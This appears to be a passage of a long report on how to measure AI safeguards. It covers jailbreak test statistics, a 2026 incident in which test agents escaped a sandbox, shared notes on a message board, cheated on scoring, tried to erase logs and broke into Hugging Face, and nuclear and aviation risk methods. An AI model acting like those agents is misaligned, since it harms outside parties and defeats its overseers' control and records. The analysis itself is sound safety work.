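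*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) reports no universal jailbreak, which means only that no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. An attack that answered six of the questions, or all eight in less detail, would not have counted as universal, but it might still have helped someone.

### Effort as a measure

Government testers have had more success than Anthropic's. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. Since every system could be broken, the useful result is how much work it took to break each one. The institute compared two systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first and more than 7 hours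 to break the second, about 40 times as long.

That is progress, but hours of effort are an unstable measure. The expert needed only 10 minutes to break the first system because a public attack worked on it, while the second required a new attack. Once someone publishes the 7-hour attack, the next person may need only minutes, until the company fixes the weakness. Attackers can also automate the work. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks, even against the best-defended systems.

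Protection also varies with what the attacker wants. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the institute's testers took about 5 hours to get past the safeguards against biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A company that publishes only its best figure could easily give the wrong impression of how safe its model is.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models and calculated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It defined a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For xAI's Grok 4.5, finding an attack that worked in every domain tested cost $58, and finding one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Finding a universal jailbreak for Google's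 Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one in this way would cost more than $14,000.

FAR.AI tested all four models under the same conditions, so its ranking is more informative than a company's comparison of its new model with its old one. The $14,000 price is harder to interpret. FAR.AI assumed an attacker who makes little effort, and reported that an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models. That price would deter a casual attacker, but not a government or a well-funded terrorist group.

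### What a clean record can prove

Suppose testers attack a filter *n* times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out any *p* that would make the result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3.

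After 3,000 clean trials, the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. To lower that limit to one in a million, they would need about 3 million clean trials. At the pace of Anthropic's latest test, this would take roughly 26,000 hours, or thirteen people working full time for a year. The same arithmetic limits what testing can prove about aircraft software.

The formula makes a filter look better than the evidence justifies if the trials aren't independent. One tester might try hundreds of variations on a single idea, and if the idea is bad, they will all fail. Counting testers instead of attempts is safer. All 183 of Anthropic's first testers failed to find a universal jailbreak, so the formula gives an upper limit of 1.6% on the share of similar people who would find one with similar effort. In the public test, one of the 339 participants (0.3%) found one.

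The two results are consistent. If each tester has a 0.3% chance of success, there is a 58% chance that all 183 testers in a group fail. The first test was therefore more likely than not to have no successes, even if the filter was no stronger then than in the public test. If a thousand such people attack the filter, there is a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. One success may be enough for a universal jailbreak, because other people can copy it.

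The 1.6% limit also holds only if future attackers resemble the testers. Real attackers study the defence and choose the methods that seem most likely to beat it. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of automated attempts to get help with 7,826 harmful requests. Attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's responses. A company could replay old attacks 3 million times and report a failure rate below one in a million for a filter that an adaptive attacker could beat quickly.

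A test can also overstate how easily a safeguard will be broken, since most people who want to misuse a model are less skilled than professional testers. But catastrophic risk depends mostly on the few who are more skilled or more patient than the testers, and they are the hardest to recruit.

### Whether the score tracks the harm

A precise failure rate can still measure the wrong thing. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies two standards from the social sciences, reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistent a measurement is, and validity is how well it reflects what people want to know. A bathroom scale that always shows three kilograms too much is reliable but not valid.

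Reliability is usually the easier of the two to improve. In its public test, for example, Anthropic found that its automatic grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those on one question. It corrected the faults and regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed seven questions but not the eighth.

Validity is harder to establish because testers count a model's answers rather than the real-world attacks the public cares about. The UK AI Security Institute warns that its own measure doesn't show whether an answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Jailbreaks can also make a model less capable. In Anthropic's tests, some jailbreaks lowered models' scores on a set of advanced science questions from 74% to as low as 32%, so an attacker might get past the filter and still receive bad advice. Other jailbreaks lowered scores less, and Anthropic expects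 attackers to find some that preserve more of the model's ability.

Fable 5 became the subject of a public dispute over what counts as a harmful failure. When it detects a risky request in cybersecurity or biology, it passes the request to an older, less capable model. SecurityWeek reported that a hacker claimed to have bypassed this safeguard shortly after launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Amazon researchers then found another way past the safeguards and reported it to the US government, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged*.

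On 12 June 2026 the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company withdrew both models from everyone because it couldn't check its users' nationality. It restored them on 1 July with a new classifier to block the jailbreak technique. Willison (2026) reproduces Anthropic's defence that the jailbreak was narrow and gave people nothing they couldn't already get from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If Anthropic was right, the jailbreak added almost nothing to the risk of a cyberattack, but a test that counts jailbreaks would still record it as a failure.

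Testers can measure something more closely related to harm by studying what people achieve with a model. The UK AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write laboratory plans for an experiment with viruses. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan as those who used only the internet (95% range 2.8 to 7.9). Repeating this comparison with and without a filter would show how much of that advantage the filter removes. It would still not measure any later steps, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police.

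A valid measure can stop being valid once someone has a reason to score well, which economists call Goodhart's law. If governments bought only models that withstood a particular list of attacks, companies could train their filters on that list and leave other weaknesses unfixed. FAR.AI's standard for safeguards has this problem in a mild form, because it consists of known attacks that other companies already defend against. FAR.AI presents it as a minimum and says passing it doesn't make a model secure.

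AI models cheat on tests too. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all its tests of models' cyber abilities. An inflated ability score might only cause a false alarm, but cheating becomes dangerous when training rewards it, as OpenAI's training did before the attack on Hugging Face. One OpenAI agent was told to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to read the original, copied it and received a reward.

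A safety score might rise only because models are getting more capable, since a more capable model does better on almost any test that takes skill, including one labelled a safety test. The institute checked whether capability explains resistance to attack, and found that models' scores on difficult science questions accounted for only about a tenth of the variation (R² = 0.097). Resistance to jailbreaks therefore seems largely separate from capability, so companies have to invest in it and can't expect it to improve automatically with the next model.

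Models sometimes detect a test and behave differently, as the institute saw in a few of its own records, so a model that behaves well in a test may not behave well in ordinary use.

A filter's score differs from catastrophic risk mainly because a filter protects only the service it runs on. An attacker whom Claude refuses can try Grok, or download an open model and cheaply remove its safeguards. The institute estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months. If that holds, a perfect filter on a closed model would delay the spread of a new dangerous ability by less than a year. The institute still considers the delay worthwhile because governments can use it to strengthen other defences, such as the DNA order screening that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. But estimating residual risk from a filter's failure rate also requires an estimate of how many attackers would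 go elsewhere.

### The Hugging Face incident

A developer's safeguards may not cover all of its own work. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could exploit software flaws. It ran the test in a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off some safeguards, including the classifiers that block dangerous cyber work for its customers. The agents also ran without the standing instructions to stay within bounds that customers' agents receive, and without auto-review, in which another model checks risky actions before they happen. Agents escaped from the sandbox and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face's systems.

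The sandbox was the main safeguard still in use, and it had failed before. OpenAI, in its technical report on the incident, traces the problem to May, when agents in training began leaving notes for each other on an internal server that supplied them with software. By 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed some of this activity. On 27 June a security alert led responders to agents working on ExploitGym. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

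The server crashed on 4 July. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it, and over the next two days OpenAI shut the server down and closed the weaknesses it knew about. OpenAI resumed cyber testing on 7 July. By 8 July agents were exploiting a different flaw to reach the internet. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI linked its agents to it.

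Most of this timeline comes from OpenAI. The company commissioned an outside investigation, but it covered only 7 to 13 July and so left out the earlier warnings, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR has since called for independent investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned fixes would remove the cause. It expects a full investigation like this to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

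On one reading, ordinary safeguards would have prevented the incident. Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, compares it to crash-testing cars without seatbelts, airbags or automatic brakes and concluding that cars are inherently unsafe. According to the Breakthrough Journal, there is similarly no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

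OpenAI's later experiments support this reading. It built a new test of how often agents try to break into systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the agents had the instructions and surrounding software that customers' versions use. OpenAI also found that auto-review, when run on records of the incident, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. A newer system that monitors the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

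These results are preliminary, and OpenAI obtained them after it knew what to look for. A hundredfold reduction may also be too small when many agents are at work. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, puts the number of agents involved at about 1,200. If each had a 50% chance of trying to break into something (an illustrative figure), a hundredfold reduction would lower that to 0.5%. Six agents would still try on average, and any of them could have posted what it learned where the others would find it. An earlier alert might not have helped much, since the staff who responded to the alert on 27 June let the test continue.

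The other reading is that OpenAI didn't know what to measure. ExploitGym measured whether agents could exploit software flaws, but not whether they would stay within their task while doing so. OpenAI created a test for that only after the incident. It had monitored models' reasoning mainly in agents that write code for its staff, and less closely in research like this. Its incident managers still did not understand on 6 July that agents were coordinating through a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses these missed signals, and CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considered the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security.

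OpenAI could have measured several of these things in advance, using the records it later reviewed.

| What OpenAI could have measured | What its report shows |
|---|---|
| How often agents probe systems outside their task | The rate rose during a training run behind the research model |
| How often agents share data through unofficial channels | Serious cases rose sharply during training |
| How many test tasks no model can solve | 198 of 898, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among them |
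| How long it takes to halt a test after an alert | About three weeks from the first alert about ExploitGym until OpenAI shut it down for good |

The clearest missed opportunity was to compare agents' behaviour on solvable and unsolvable tasks in June, which would probably have revealed the problem. ExploitGym had already warned that some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI later found that agents were more likely to join the message board when their task was hard and they had longer to work on it. Greenblatt adds that agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours and then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. Testing how well the scoring system resisted tampering might have exposed this too.

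The two readings are compatible, but the second explains more. Hanania is right that the incident is weak evidence about the products customers use. But his crash-test analogy leaves out the test environment. When engineers deliberately remove a model's safeguards, that environment has to contain it, and nobody had tested the containment well enough. The effective safeguards in OpenAI's products helped the company mainly after the incident, when it could measure what it had been missing.

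The incident also shows the limits of fixing individual flaws. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI fixed the ones its agents had used, but the agents' tendency to look for flaws remained. The company now plans several independent barriers, so that agents would have to defeat all of them, and wants its own models to attack those barriers continually. It also expects staff to pause an experiment if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. These measures can all be tested. For example, OpenAI could stage an escape without warning the on-call staff and time how long they take to stop it.

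### When the first failure might be the last

For people who expect AI to become far more capable, a more fundamental objection is that companies can test safeguards only on today's models, which people can still switch off and repair. A system that caused human extinction would be able to defeat the safeguards, and perhaps to stop anyone from trying again. A perfect record against present models would then reveal very little about the risk of extinction, because the tests would not have included such a system.

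Shapira, in *The Facade of AI Safety Will Crumble*, compares today's models to early computers built from vacuum tubes. Engineers once had to understand the electrical quirks of those machines to predict what they would do, but nobody predicts a modern computer's behaviour that way. He expects the quirks that safety researchers now study to become just as irrelevant once AI is reliably better than people at steering events towards a goal. One reader complained that the argument relied too heavily on the analogy, and it does, because Shapira doesn't show that all these quirks will become irrelevant. His concern would still hold if only a few important findings stopped applying at a higher level of ability, since nobody knows in advance which ones they would be.

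The objection is weaker against a filter for biological misuse, which has to stop people. People will not become superhuman, although AI may help them search for jailbreaks. The objection is strongest against a sandbox, which has to contain the model itself, because each new model is a stronger attacker. OpenAI's agents had already found previously unknown flaws in the software around them. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, made unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than the company's earlier models did.

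Supporters of testing reply that safeguards improve through repeated failure and repair. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, quoted in Transformer, has written that alignment is easier than people expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He thinks no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over all others, because new models need enormous investment, improve slowly during training and have so far advanced smoothly. Jan Leike of Anthropic likewise says that safeguards can develop step by step along with the models. Hanania points out that cars, aircraft and railways killed people as soon as they came into use, so the dangers of a new technology usually appear early.

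Researchers can also create some failures before they occur naturally. They train models to misbehave in small, controlled settings, then test whether their methods detect or correct the problem. Hubinger, who thinks the hardest problems still lie ahead, values these models because they allow repeated trials. Other tests track abilities that a system would need to escape control. On 11 of the UK AI Security Institute's simplified tasks for copying a model to other computers, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by the summer of 2025. The institute saw no model try to copy itself unprompted, and doing so in the real world would be harder, but such a trend gives some warning of which safeguards will soon have to withstand more.

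This reply depends on failures being visible and survivable, and on someone acting on them. The Hugging Face incident was survivable, and Hugging Face discovered the break-in within days. Some agents tried to erase or alter records of their cheating, but OpenAI says that none of the attempts it found changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. A more capable model might succeed, and OpenAI would then not know that anything needed repair. Visible signs did not guarantee action either, since the first ones appeared two months before the break-in. Writing in Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, calls the incident "a major warning shot" and thinks it may be the last one.

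Testers can narrow the gap by always using the most capable model available as the attacker, with its own safeguards switched off and stronger containment around the test. If the sandbox holds, the company has evidence about that model and weaker ones. If progress is gradual, it may reasonably expect a similar result with the next model. Anyone who expects the same sandbox to hold a much more capable system is making a forecast, and Narayanan and Kapoor's question about where forecasters get their probabilities applies to it too.

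## How nuclear power and aviation combined probabilities with required safeguards

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem in the 1950s. They could test a pump or a valve repeatedly, but they couldn't melt down reactors to measure how often a whole plant would fail. Aircraft designers later faced the same problem with flight software. Both industries came to use probabilities, but they still require designers to provide some safeguards however low the estimated risk is.

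### Barriers before probabilities

The first US reactor regulators relied on distance. A committee led by the physicist Edward Teller proposed an empty zone around each reactor, with a radius in miles equal to one-hundredth of the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts. A 250,000-kilowatt reactor would need a radius of five miles. The rule soon proved unworkable even at Hanford, a remote site where the government made plutonium for weapons, according to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel 2016), a history for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

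In 1953 a statistician at General Electric, which ran the Hanford nuclear site, suggested treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, estimating the probability of each one, and combining the results. Eight months later the company concluded that it couldn't produce realistic figures, partly because its staff couldn't imagine every way a disaster might happen.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, relied on required barriers rather than numerical probabilities. Designers had to consider every accident that seemed credible and provide safety features to deal with it. A loss of outside electricity was credible, but a meteor strike was not. Deciding which accidents were credible was already a judgement of probability, although nobody put a number on it.

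A typical plant had metal rods around the fuel, a steel vessel around the rods, emergency pumps to cool the fuel if a pipe broke, and a nearly leak-tight building around the reactor. Each layer was there in case the others failed, an approach engineers call defence in depth.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to try again to estimate accident probabilities. About 60 people worked on the project over three years. They published the results in 1975 as the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400.

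Rasmussen's team combined two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree traces the failure of one of those systems back to the faulty parts and human errors that could cause it. The team had data on pumps, pipes and valves, so it could estimate how often a whole system would fail even if no such system had ever failed.

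In an invented example, emergency cooling needs only one of two pumps, and each pump fails to start 1 time in 20. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 1 time in 400, or 0.25%. But one valve supplies both pumps, and 0.75% of the time someone has left it shut. The cooling system therefore fails about 1% of the time. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, the core melts once in 100,000 years. If the building then fails to hold the radioactivity 1 time in 10, a large release happens once in a million years. Engineers can also use the calculation to choose what to fix first. Here, making sure the valve is open would prevent three times as many cooling failures as making the pumps perfect.

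The team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by about 1980, this came to 1 in 200 a year. The team thought most core melts would kill nobody soon after the accident. It estimated a one-in-a-million chance per year that an accident at one of the 100 reactors would kill at least 1,000 people soon afterward, about the same as the chance of a meteor killing 1,000 people in an American city. It said the probabilities might be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

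After complaints from Congress, the NRC, which had taken over as regulator in 1975, appointed a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis that included both critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, couldn't tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had understated the uncertainty. They blamed scarce data, weak treatment of failures with a shared cause, and poor statistics. For example, Rasmussen's team had two very different estimates of how often a reactor would fail to shut down in an emergency, and simply took their geometric mean.

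*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a contractor's report by Science Applications, Inc., was less critical of WASH-1400. It argued that the study had probably overstated the risk by a factor of 12, but also that the study's error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13. Even reviewers who thought reactors were safer than Rasmussen's team had estimated therefore agreed that the team was overconfident.

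Lewis and colleagues still considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more, especially to compare kinds of accident and find weak points. Rasmussen's team had found that a problem with a check valve, which stops water flowing backwards, contributed most to core-melt risk in one type of reactor. By 1978 the industry had dealt with the problem wherever it occurred, which was worth doing whether or not the study's overall risk estimate was right.

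### Why shared causes dominate

On 22 March 1975, a few months before WASH-1400 appeared, human error started a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. Someone had run the cables of separate safety systems too close together, against the rules, and the fire disabled several systems that were supposed to back each other up. After five and a half hours the operators had lost control of all eleven pressure-relief valves, and their only source of extra water was a pump meant for another purpose and too small for the job. They repaired the valves in time. Lewis and colleagues noted that nobody reading WASH-1400 would have picked out fire as an important cause of accidents.

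Rasmussen's team analysed the fire in an appendix and calculated a 63% chance that the last four valves would have failed sooner than they did. The four valves had stopped working because they shared a tank of compressed air that ran out, but the calculation treated their failures as random. Lewis and colleagues compared this to seeing a car go 250 miles on one tank of petrol and giving it about a one-in-seven chance of going 500 miles on the next.

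A shared cause makes barriers more likely to fail together. Suppose a plant has two barriers, and each fails 1 in 100 times the plant needs it. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail together 1 in 10,000 times. But if 10% of the first barrier's failures have a cause that also disables the second, both fail together at least 1 in 1,000 times (0.01 × 0.1), which is ten times as often.

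Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared cause. If the remaining failures of each barrier are independent, they coincide on about 1 occasion in 12,000 (0.009 × 0.009). Halving these independent failures in both barriers would reduce the joint failure rate by about 6%, while halving the shared failures would reduce it by almost half. A third barrier would make little difference if the same fire could disable it too.

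When barriers fail independently, a disaster requires several unlikely failures at once, so each extra barrier makes it much rarer. But a single shared cause can disable all the barriers together. As the individual barriers become more reliable, more of the remaining risk comes from whatever they have in common.

Testing each barrier separately would not reveal this, because each would still fail 1 time in 100. Under the 3/*n* rule, it would take about 30,000 joint tests without a joint failure to show that both barriers fail together less than once in 10,000 occasions.

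Lewis and colleagues pointed out that independence also gives operators a chance to learn. Suppose an accident requires three independent failures, each with a 1 in 100 chance. The first two failures will occur together about 100 times for every accident, and operators can study those cases. A shared cause can turn normal operation into a disaster without such warnings. Lewis and colleagues therefore recommended guarding directly against events that can disable many systems at once, such as fires, earthquakes and floods.

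The tsunami that struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in 2011 was an event of this kind. It flooded most of the backup generators, and three reactors melted down. In 2008, the plant's operator had put off building stronger tsunami defences.

### Risk estimates alongside requirements

In January 1979 the NRC accepted the review's findings. In a statement its chairman sent to Congress, the NRC said it did not consider the study's estimate of overall risk reliable (Hendrie, 1979). It told its staff they could use the study's probabilities to compare designs or requirements, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision.

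Ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, then part of the core melted. The containment building kept in most of the radioactivity.

WASH-1400, the reactor safety study by Rasmussen's team, ranked small leaks and human error among the important sources of risk. Six months before the Three Mile Island accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and rules did not reflect this. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits Rasmussen's team with identifying weaknesses that led to the accident, and says this restored the study's reputation.

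The accident supported the ranking more than the estimated total rate of core melts. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the chance of at least one core melt in 400 reactor-years is about 2%, and US plants had run for only several hundred reactor-years. One accident cannot prove the estimate wrong, but it gave the NRC another reason not to rely on it.

In 1986 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission set safety goals against which it could compare risk estimates. For a person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The commission set the same proportion for cancer deaths. WASH-1400 estimated that the average American had a 1 in 1,600 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first goal comes to about 1 in 1.6 million a year. The goals weren't a regulation, though they influenced later regulatory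 decisions. They also counted only deaths and left out harms such as displacement, and the Fukushima accident later forced more than 100,000 people to leave their homes.

The NRC endorsed wider use of risk estimates in 1995, and in 1998 it published Regulatory Guide 1.174 for plant owners who want to change their safety arrangements. The NRC calls its approach "risk-informed", which Bartel explains as combining probabilities with engineering judgement. For example, an owner who wants to test a backup pump less often must estimate how much this would raise the chance of core damage. Under the guide, an increase of less than one in a million per reactor per year counts as very small. But the owner must also show that the plant would keep its layers of protection and adequate safety margins, so calculating that the plant hardly ever needs the pump would not be enough to justify removing it.

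The layers of protection are useful partly because the risk estimate may be wrong. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of the nuclear industry, argues that plant risk studies assume workers make far fewer mistakes than they do. If so, an owner who removed every layer that seemed unnecessary according to the estimate would remove protection the plant needed. The estimates are also useful, because a list of required barriers doesn't show which ones deserve the most inspection.

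### Aircraft and their software

Aviation uses a stricter limit. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*). A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

Regulators derived this limit from past accident rates. Airliners had averaged about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. For new designs to be no worse, all their systems together could cause at most one such accident per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft could fail catastrophically in about 100 ways, so they allowed each type of failure at most once per billion hours.

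The FAA's 1988 guidance combines this limit with a required safeguard. Designers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and make sure the aircraft can still land if one does.

Engineers can often show that hardware meets the limit by combining the failure rates of its parts. If each of two independent systems has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing during a one-hour flight, both fail on one flight in ten billion. Software is different because it doesn't wear out. It fails when it meets a situation its programmers handled wrongly, and every copy has the same fault.

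Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined whether testing could show that software meets the limit, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). By the 3/*n* rule, the software would have to run for about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take more than 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on 1,000 computers. Any change to the program might introduce a new fault, so the testing would have to start again.

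Butler and Finelli also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that a majority could outvote a faulty version. This gives a very low failure rate only if the versions fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli concluded that establishing independence at the required level would also take an impossible amount of testing.

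Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose an observer initially considers all failure rates equally plausible for a program, then watches it run for *t* hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%. She would have to watch it run without failure for about a billion hours before she could put the chance of failure in the next hour at one in a billion. She could reach that estimate sooner only if she had strong grounds for confidence before the test.

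Aviation regulators set requirements for how software is developed and tested instead of asking for its failure rate. Under DO-178, the industry standard for aircraft software, these requirements get stricter as the consequences of a failure get worse. If a fault could cause a crash, developers must trace the code to written requirements, have other people check much of the work, and run tests showing that each condition in a decision can affect the result. The standard states that following these steps does not establish a failure rate for the software.

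These steps also do not guarantee that the requirements are right. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software acted on a single faulty sensor, as its specification allowed.

### The Challenger estimates

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

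Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The chance of losing a shuttle by then was about 1 in 4,000 by the managers' estimate and 22% by the engineers'. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in every 68 flights.

Bartel recounts that NASA adopted fault trees in the 1960s and later backed away from them because the numbers they produced were so uncertain. The managers' figure looked far more certain but had no comparable analysis behind it. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Managers took the safe return of those flights as evidence of a safety margin, and then a seal failed on Challenger.

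It's hard to tell how much the figure influenced the decision to launch, since managers may have quoted it because they were already confident. But an estimate of 1 in 100,000 gave them no reason to investigate the seals. To build a fault tree that included the seals, they would have had to estimate how often a seal might fail, and the damage on earlier flights would have been relevant evidence.

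### What carries over to AI

Defence in depth carries over to AI most easily. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI planned several independent barriers. Experience with nuclear power suggests checking what such barriers have in common. If a company uses one version of a model to monitor another, both may overlook the same danger. Two filters trained on the same examples may let through the same disguised request.

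A company can test whether two barriers share a weakness by collecting attacks that got past the first and counting how many also get past the second. If the second barrier misses a much larger share of these than of attacks in general, the two share a weakness. The company can also record every case in which one barrier failed and another held, since Lewis and colleagues wanted operators to learn from these partial failures.

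Event trees and fault trees can also help find weak points in AI safeguards, even when nobody trusts the total probability. Researchers have begun to build similar quantitative risk models of AI. The total is harder to estimate for AI than it was for reactors. Rasmussen's team had failure data for pumps and valves, while Murray and colleagues report that data on harm from AI are scarce. The team could also focus on accidents that melt the fuel, because a reactor can release a large amount of radioactivity only if its fuel melts. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, argue that general-purpose AI has no bounded set of failures that analysts can specify in advance.

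AI systems also change faster than nuclear plants. AI companies replace their leading models within months, so data on how one model fails may be out of date before anyone has collected much of it. Rasmussen's team studied two plants in detail and applied the results to 100, though Lewis and colleagues objected that the two were not typical in how they would cope with a failed emergency shutdown.

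Deliberate attacks are also hard to include in probability estimates. Rasmussen's team left sabotage out of its calculations, and Lewis and colleagues approved because nobody could estimate its probability with any confidence. The one-in-a-billion limit for aircraft also covers failures but not deliberate attacks such as bombs. With AI, the attacker may be a person looking for a jailbreak or the model itself, and unlike a failing mechanical part, either can adapt to the safeguard.

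AI models resemble aircraft software more than pumps, since every copy of a model has the same faults and no practical amount of testing could show a failure rate of one in a billion. As in aviation, a regulator could require stricter development work and more independent checking when the possible harm is greater. But developers can't trace a neural network's behaviour to written requirements as they can with ordinary code, because the model learns it from data.

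Both older industries also need a regulator's permission. A reactor can't operate without a licence from the NRC, and an airliner can't carry passengers without the FAA's approval. A US company doesn't need a licence to release an AI model. If its engineers think the risk is too high, they have to persuade their managers, as the engineers who warned about Challenger's seals tried to do the night before the launch.

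## Risk models and safety cases that use safeguard tests as inputs

An engineer who wants to stop a risky release has to show her managers how a test result relates to harm. She can use a quantitative risk model, which splits a route to harm into steps, gives each step a number with its uncertainty, and combines the numbers. She can also ask the people who favour the release for a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Both methods use test results where they exist and expert judgement for everything else.

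### Six steps from a scenario to a distribution

In December 2025 Murray and colleagues published a six-step method for modelling AI risks, developed at the research organisation SaferAI. They worked out the method using cyberattacks, where AI already adds to the harm and past incidents provide some data.

Analysts begin by choosing scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. SaferAI's categories allow 560 combinations, far too many to model, so analysts keep those that are realistic, common in the past or likely to change greatly with AI.

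In the second step, the analysts split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a success does. They then split the chance of success by stage of the attack. A ransomware gang, for instance, must get into a company's network, gain wider access rights and move between machines before it can lock the files and demand money. Experts find narrow questions easier to answer, but every split commits the analysts to a particular route, and they may leave out routes an expert would have allowed for in a broader judgement.

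The third step is to estimate the baseline, which is the harm attackers would do without AI. The analysts use crime statistics and past incidents, and an expert reviews each model. To test the review, they once falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model before sending it out. The reviewer objected to all three, but the test covered only one reviewer and one model.

Next, the analysts choose indicators of what an AI model can do. These could include trials that compare people working with and without AI, but Murray and colleagues mostly use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Benchmarks are cheap to run, and anyone can repeat them on a new model.

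The fifth step connects the indicators to the scenario through expert elicitation, a structured way to obtain probability judgements where data are lacking. The analysts choose a hacking task and ask each expert to imagine an AI model that can reliably solve that task but nothing harder. The expert then estimates how likely a criminal gang with that model would be to complete one stage of the attack, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. The experts answer alone, discuss their differences and answer again. They do this for about five levels of AI ability.

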